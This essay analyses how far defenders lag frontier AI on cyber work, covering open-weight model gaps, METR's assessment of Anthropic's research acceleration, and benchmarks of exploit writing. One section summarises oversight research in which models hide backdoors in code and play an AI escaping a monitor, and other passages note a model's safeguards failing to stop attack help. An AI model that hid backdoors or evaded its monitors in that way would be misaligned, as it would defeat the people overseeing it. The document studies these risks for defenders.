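Security teams care most about the lag in hacking ability because it gives them some idea of what criminals will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025.

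On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks took 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also warns that the short lag doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

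By October, GLM-5.3 had become the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Barry compared it with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The 6-7 month lag he found is at the upper end of AISI's range, though he and AISI used different tests.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, ranks differently depending on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 in tests of building web pages. But when the British and American institutes jointly tested its ability to write exploits, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is very uncertain because it is based only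 on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

Moonshot then tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the model's general improvement raised the score much more than filtering lowered it.

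Criminals got a model that was far better at hacking than the one before, even though its developer had tried to limit this. Those limits presumably also made Kimi somewhat less helpful to security teams that run it on their own machines for legitimate testing, because testing and attacking require much of the same knowledge.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up overall. AISI found that their lag in hacking had shrunk, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch had put it at about three months. On Mozilla's figures, the task length that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If that continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and the trend is based on few models, so I don't put much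 weight on this projection.

### Whether one company's public models are far ahead

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Anthropic's lead among public models lasted about a week. On 17 November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

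OpenAI had also come close to Mythos Preview in the spring with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos at rewriting programs and slightly ahead on the hacking puzzles, but well behind at building exploits. A defender willing to switch suppliers could therefore get a model of similar ability for some kinds of work after about eight weeks, rather than waiting 15 weeks for Fable 5. CAISI tested both models with the developers' separate filters turned off, so ordinary users of GPT-5.5 would have had less help with hacking. Brinton's average compares Anthropic only with itself, so it overstates the gap for anyone who can use other companies' models.

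All this is evidence against any one company having already pulled far ahead. OpenAI would probably have struggled to match Fable 5.2 so quickly if Anthropic's faster research had given it a large and growing lead in the models it sells.

Companies whose public models are equally capable may still differ in how good their internal models are, because the leader only has to release a model good enough to match its rivals'. METR's chart includes Anthropic's internal models but not OpenAI's, so it can't show which company's internal models are better.

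Public models can also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay is less sure and finds that a jump followed by a smaller speed-up also fits the data quite well.

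### How much the scores tell a defender

The index scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's table from the spring, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with a range of 156 to 167. The ranges overlap even though the scores are almost 8 points apart. Anthropic's index uses more benchmarks, which should make it more precise, but dprkay still thinks some of the pattern in METR's chart could be noise. Brinton's average also depends on a handful of internal models from one company, and other companies may keep their models internal for longer or shorter periods.

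Benchmark tuning could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic might train its models harder for the internal benchmarks in its index, which would inflate their scores. But METR's estimate of the speed-up falls when it includes other developers' models, and one explanation it offers is that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

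A bigger problem is that benchmarks mostly consist of tidy tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. A security team responding to a break-in, for example, has incomplete records, can't switch off the affected system, and has no known correct answer to check its work against.

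Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths that people had extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This makes it risky to turn a 5-point ECI lead into a claim about how much more work a defender could get done. It doesn't show that the gap between two models is 33 times too large, since both models' task lengths could be overestimated by the same factor.

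Index scores can also understate the companies' advantage. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Even if a town council had the same model as Anthropic's staff, it couldn't afford to have thousands of copies search its software for flaws.

For some attacks, though, a model doesn't need to be near the frontier. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update, so attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Because Mozilla had already found and fixed these flaws, users needed faster updates rather than a stronger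 bug-finding model.

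## Whether one developer is pulling ahead: the assessment inside Anthropic

If one company's research keeps speeding up and its rivals' doesn't, defenders who can't use its models fall further behind every month. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the closest look anyone has taken at whether this is happening. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

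Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of AI models for the work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to judge them from records and what staff told it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

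Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have helped show whether the company's safety research, which is also a defence, is getting its share of the extra speed.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other AI developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially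 sensitive.

That reason is plausible, because an account of how one company sped up its research would be useful to its rivals, and publishing it might narrow the gap between companies while making all of them faster. But withholding the evidence means everyone else has to trust METR. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also cautions that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it.

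### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. News reports tended to leave out the limit to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

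The published part of the case is based on the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the newest benchmarks are easier than the index assumes, recent models have improved less than their scores indicate. Most of METR's alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the AECI alone isn't enough to rule out that Anthropic has hardly accelerated.

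The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with more heavily tuned models presumably understates its recent progress.

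If the old figures were too low, Anthropic has sped up less than the 1.9 suggests. But if its rivals tune their models more, a security team using a rival's model is further behind Anthropic than the scores show.

### What the internal models add

The internal models help determine whether Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos or has become lastingly faster, which the public models leave unclear. If it jumped once, outsiders catch up on release day, but if the speed-up lasts, each later wait for a release leaves them further behind than the same wait would have before.

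On METR's chart, the later internal models kept scoring above the old trend, so a lasting change is more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that including these models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

dprkay's alternative fit has a jump at Mythos and a smaller speed-up afterwards, with the later pace 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio rises to 1.69 if the fit allows ten weeks for Anthropic's staff to benefit from using Mythos. dprkay guesses that the pace has recently reached about double and was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. Even on a fairly sceptical reading of the chart, Anthropic has sped up substantially, though perhaps later and by less than the headline number implies.

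### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up because it had more computing power, more or better staff, or AI that helped with the research. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. (That computing power was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if it had started growing faster.)

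METR found it much harder to separate AI's contribution from that of staff. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring, and one favoured a cause other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

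METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR reached this conclusion by judgement rather than measurement. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI seems mostly to make human researchers faster.

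If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress in a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

### What Anthropic told the public

METR's estimate is very close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace. The baseline includes both the progress the company would expect without much help from AI and its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. It must also be plausible that automating research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling, so a contribution of 1.7 from AI could be enough.

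METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Another was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, partly because models had become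 too capable for its best task-based tests.

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below the threshold of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

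METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic then revised its position within about two weeks, in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.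 The documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had stated that this model didn't meet the threshold, though Anthropic was unsure.

It makes sense to count expectations because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind those models is already finished, and a company that waits for the scores will always act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's assessment. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by mid-July, the public learned of it nearly four months later.

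Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to internal measures. It plans to keep records of critical AI development and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also wants its own testers to be better at finding ways round its safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but the company won't commit to taking those alone.

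### Reasons for doubt

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, has a less dramatic explanation for METR's result. The earlier near-doubling in the best public models' pace, in 2024, came with the first reasoning models. Companies train these models to work through problems at length, and reward them for correct answers. OpenAI's models account for that speed-up, and Anthropic's show a similar one only in late 2025. So each company has doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later. Because Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, it's slightly faster now too, and this let it catch up and take the lead.

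Epoch AI also links the industry's acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024. The late start fits the view, held by both METR and Anthropic, that factors other than AI helped in 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high since. According to nostalgebraist, it would have stayed high anyway, as OpenAI's did. METR thinks AI is now the main reason, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that view, so outsiders can't settle the question.

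Another reason for doubt is that producing more code doesn't mean doing proportionally more research. Anthropic's engineers ship on average 8 times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this could mean, in an analysis with which some colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic model in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, their overall output rises by a factor of

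U = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding, producing 8 times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. Kwa also varied how well code substitutes for other work, and the result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. If code is a poor substitute, for instance, researchers who finish coding quickly move on to other tasks, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could have produced 8 times as much code.

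Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.77 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

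The true effect could be smaller, partly because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the 8-fold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this with the assumption that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, and estimates that researchers are only 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

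People also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Someone has to review all this code. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which human review absorbed the gains from coding agents, so developers wrote more code without finishing more software.

Kwa nevertheless thinks coding agents probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. The analysis dates from July and leaves out any help with work other than coding. It is a good argument against reading "8 times the code" as "8 times the research", but gives little reason to dismiss AI's contribution.

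Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), asking how much more productive researchers must be if AI really has doubled Anthropic's progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, researchers' speed would have to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's final estimate is roughly 10 times.

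This is far above Kwa's figure. With Kwa's 2.8 as the input, and without the adjustment for easy ideas running out, Cotra's model gives overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Perhaps AI became much more useful between the spring and October, or METR attributes too much of the progress to AI, or Cotra's model requires too high a figure.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's figure. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the result little weight. METR has reason to be careful with self-reports, because developers in its early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

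### What later tests and forecasts add

METR followed its assessment with tests of public models, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the abilities that matter most for AI research as fast-improving and increasingly hard to measure. Its results make rapid progress more believable, but tests of public models can't show how far ahead the internal ones are. The measurement problem affects the AECI too, since models now score near the top of more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. A future speed-up could therefore be harder for outsiders to detect than this one.

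The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after reading METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

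In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by 10 November they all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They take METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A superhuman AI researcher kept inside one company would be close to the worst case for defenders elsewhere. But the new forecasts aren't independent evidence that one is coming, because they depend heavily on METR's estimate and therefore on data the forecasters haven't seen. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That supports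 the forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details of this finding as well.

People's reactions also depend partly on what they expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Mowshowitz himself had expected something like METR's result, so he changed his mind only slightly.

### Whether Anthropic is gaining on outsiders

Anthropic has probably pulled further ahead of people who have to wait for its models. A 90-day wait now leaves them about 7 points behind on the AECI, compared with roughly 4 before October 2025. The gap is between 5 and 11 points across the range that wouldn't surprise METR. How far behind defenders actually are depends on how long Anthropic keeps each model to itself, and for part of 2026 its internal lead was under 2 points.

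There's much less evidence that Anthropic is gaining on other leading companies, because nobody has published a similar investigation of them. METR got access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of misaligned AI agents inside those companies, not how fast their research was progressing.

Revenue growth could help Anthropic pull away, because revenue pays for computing power. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* observed that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. But that growth had slowed by October, and in November OpenAI's best public model still matched Anthropic's within about a week.

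OpenAI's researchers are also using much more AI. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. Higher spending doesn't prove faster progress, but it is a reason not to assume that only Anthropic has sped up. If OpenAI has sped up just as much, defenders who can use its models aren't falling behind as they would if they had to rely on a slower developer.

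## What an older model costs a defender: controlled tests

Being a few months behind hurts defenders only if an older model does their work noticeably worse. The cleanest test is to give older and newer models the same task. Researchers have done this with overseeing other models and finding flaws in software, two jobs that defenders give to AI.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an adversary.

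- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge has to pick the right one. The judge is the overseer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious change in a working program, and the overseer has to decide whether the program is clean.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates and decides who won.

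The researchers paired up to 14 models in each game and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer should win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of the time, one who is 100 points behind wins 36%, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game in one role. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected that as general ability increases, skill at a game would stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. The slope of that line determines how much a gap in general ability hurts the overseer.

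The slopes varied a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable adversaries did hardly any better than weak ones, while more capable overseers did clearly better. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. Backdoor Code was the only game in which adversaries gained more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. So in Debate and Wargames, two of the four games, an overseer limited to an old model loses little when a stronger adversary appears, though it would still benefit from an upgrade.

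Suppose, using invented numbers, that both sides gain one game point for every point of general ability, and that the overseer leads the game by 300 points when the two are equally capable. If the adversary is 400 points more capable, the overseer is 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time.

The overseer may do better by working in steps. It first checks a model only 200 points more capable than itself and, if that check succeeds, trusts this model to check the one 200 points above it. At each step the overseer is now 100 points ahead in the game and wins 64% of the time, so both steps succeed 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). But more steps aren't always better, because every step has to succeed. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

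Engels and colleagues used this method to estimate the best achievable success rate in each game when the adversary is 400 points more capable. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimate for Debate was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

I wouldn't take these percentages too literally. The strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart, so the 400-point figures extend the fitted lines well beyond the tested range. The adversaries were also acting on instructions, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. The ratings don't convert into months either, so we can't use them to predict how an overseer with last quarter's model would do.

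Earlier research tested whether a weak model could train a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could end up more accurate than their teachers. This was encouraging because it meant that a teacher's mistakes needn't limit what the stronger model learns.

Later work found that the supervisor's quality still matters a great deal. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found that the method is limited mainly by the weak model and by what the training rewards. The weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If the strong model trains on the weak model's answers for too long, it learns the mistakes too. The method mostly helps developers, since an outside evaluator usually can't retrain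 the model it is checking.

Monitoring is closer to what overseers do every day. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is the original account of its monitoring experiment, in which detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. METR also measured how much seeing the agent's written reasoning helps the monitor. METR calls the results preliminary but hopes that measurements like these will show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

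OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* treats successful monitoring as depending on both how much a model's output reveals and how much of that the monitor can detect. An overseer with an older model might therefore partly compensate by seeing more of the monitored model's output, if the company allows it.

The OpenAI paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything is useless even though it catches every bad case, and it scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

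### Finding flaws and exploiting them

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software. The model gets a description of each flaw and must write code that triggers a crash. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time. Anthropic described the difference as substantial (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

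The measured gap later shrank from 16 points to 9, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a revised figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, taken from Anthropic's documentation for the next Opus model. Epoch AI also estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so the top models have little room left to improve on the test. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the best models were scoring close to the maximum.

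The difference is far larger when a model has to write an exploit, an attack that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 past vulnerabilities. With two hours per task and the software's extra defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. In an earlier test on flaws in Firefox, Anthropic got 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview and two from Opus 4.6, in several hundred attempts.

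Opus 4.6 was only about two months older than Mythos Preview, so even a short lag can worsen a defender's results by 9 points on one task and by a factor of ten on another.

By July, ordinary users could get much of Mythos's capability from a public model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with its predecessor and with the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests with safeguards off.

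| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The OSS-Fuzz test gives the model a starting point in an open-source program but no clue about where a flaw might be, so it tests flaw-finding better than CyberGym does. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and was well behind only at turning them into exploits.

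(The 38.5% for Opus 4.8 may be a mistake. Epoch AI gives 61.5%, citing the documentation for Mythos 5. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them could be the share of failures.)

The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller difference between the models. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack simulated company networks, and judged the model about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at taking over a small, weakly protected network from the inside.

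Users don't get everything in the Opus 5 column, though. They can search source code for flaws, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that requests for exploits go to Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable. Anthropic used the same fallback when it tested the later Opus 5.5. So for exploits, users without special permission get at best the results in the first column, however new their model is.

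A developer may also deliberately make a newer public model weaker at security work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the company experimented with reducing the model's hacking abilities during training.

The near-tie in finding flaws also didn't last long. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests, including OSS-Fuzz. But the public Fable 5.1 came out at the same time and can also search source code, so defenders who only needed to find flaws didn't have to wait for access to Mythos.

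### Whether defenders need the exploits

Even defenders who never attack anyone may need exploits to prove that flaws are real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. If so, a team with an older model can find many of the same flaws but will spend more time separating them from false alarms.

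The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this. Several AI tools had already checked curl's code before Mythos Preview scanned it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests the opposite, possibly because Firefox has far more code in which bugs can go unnoticed.

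Defenders also have to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and few of these benchmarks measure that. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* describes a test in which Fable 5 had to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. It scored 59.8% for keeping the code working but only 19.0% for making it secure. Endor Labs sells security tools and benefits if people think a model alone isn't enough. If the result is roughly right, though, a defender who upgrades to the newest public model will still have to do most of the repair work.

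### Whether weaker models can find what Mythos found

Within two days of the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could already do much of Mythos's flaw-finding. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, so he had a stake in the answer. He showed eight models the function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found the flaw. One was an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments that models read and write).

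The models had a much easier task than Mythos did. Fort had picked out the right function for them and told them that its input came from the network. Some of his other prompts hinted at the kind of error to look for. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would manage by themselves. The models' results varied far more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem, while another called the code robust.

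A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. Fort ran each of his main models three times on that code, and three of them, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, wrongly reported a flaw every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was always right about both versions. The eight-out-of-eight result is less impressive if several of the models would have reported a flaw anyway.

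Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to show a model where to look. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested five models on the same two flaws, showing them either the whole file or only the faulty function. Each model tried each flaw eight times in each version. In my combined totals for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the model's main finding identified at least part of the real problem in 2 of 32 runs with the whole file and in all 32 with only the function.

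This large effect explains how Fort and Anthropic could both be right. These models could understand the flaws but usually missed them among everything else in the file. However, Semgrep used a very simple prompt that amounted to asking the model to find the vulnerability, and a professional team would build something better.

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, attempted this with a simple scanner that runs a cheap model over every file in a program, without telling it which file or function matters. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, covering details such as where outside data comes in. It then looks for common kinds of error, and finally reviews its findings sceptically over several rounds.

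Given the whole FreeBSD file, this scanner found the flaw in all three runs with GPT-OSS-120b, in two with a smaller version of the same model, and in one with Qwen3-32B. False alarms on the repaired file nearly disappeared, and Qwen raised the only one. These models are much weaker than Opus 4.6, which never made the flaw its main finding in Semgrep's whole-file test. So a good system around the model can replace much of the help that Fort gave by hand.

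Three runs per model is very few, and Fort already knew about this flaw when he built the scanner. A better test is whether the scanner finds new flaws. He ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, on the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and he checked the best 30 to 40 using coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. The model fees for the whole project were under $100.

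When Fort tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it reliably detected only a handful, and some were missed by every model. He expects it would also miss many of AISLE's more complex findings, which involve errors in a program's logic.

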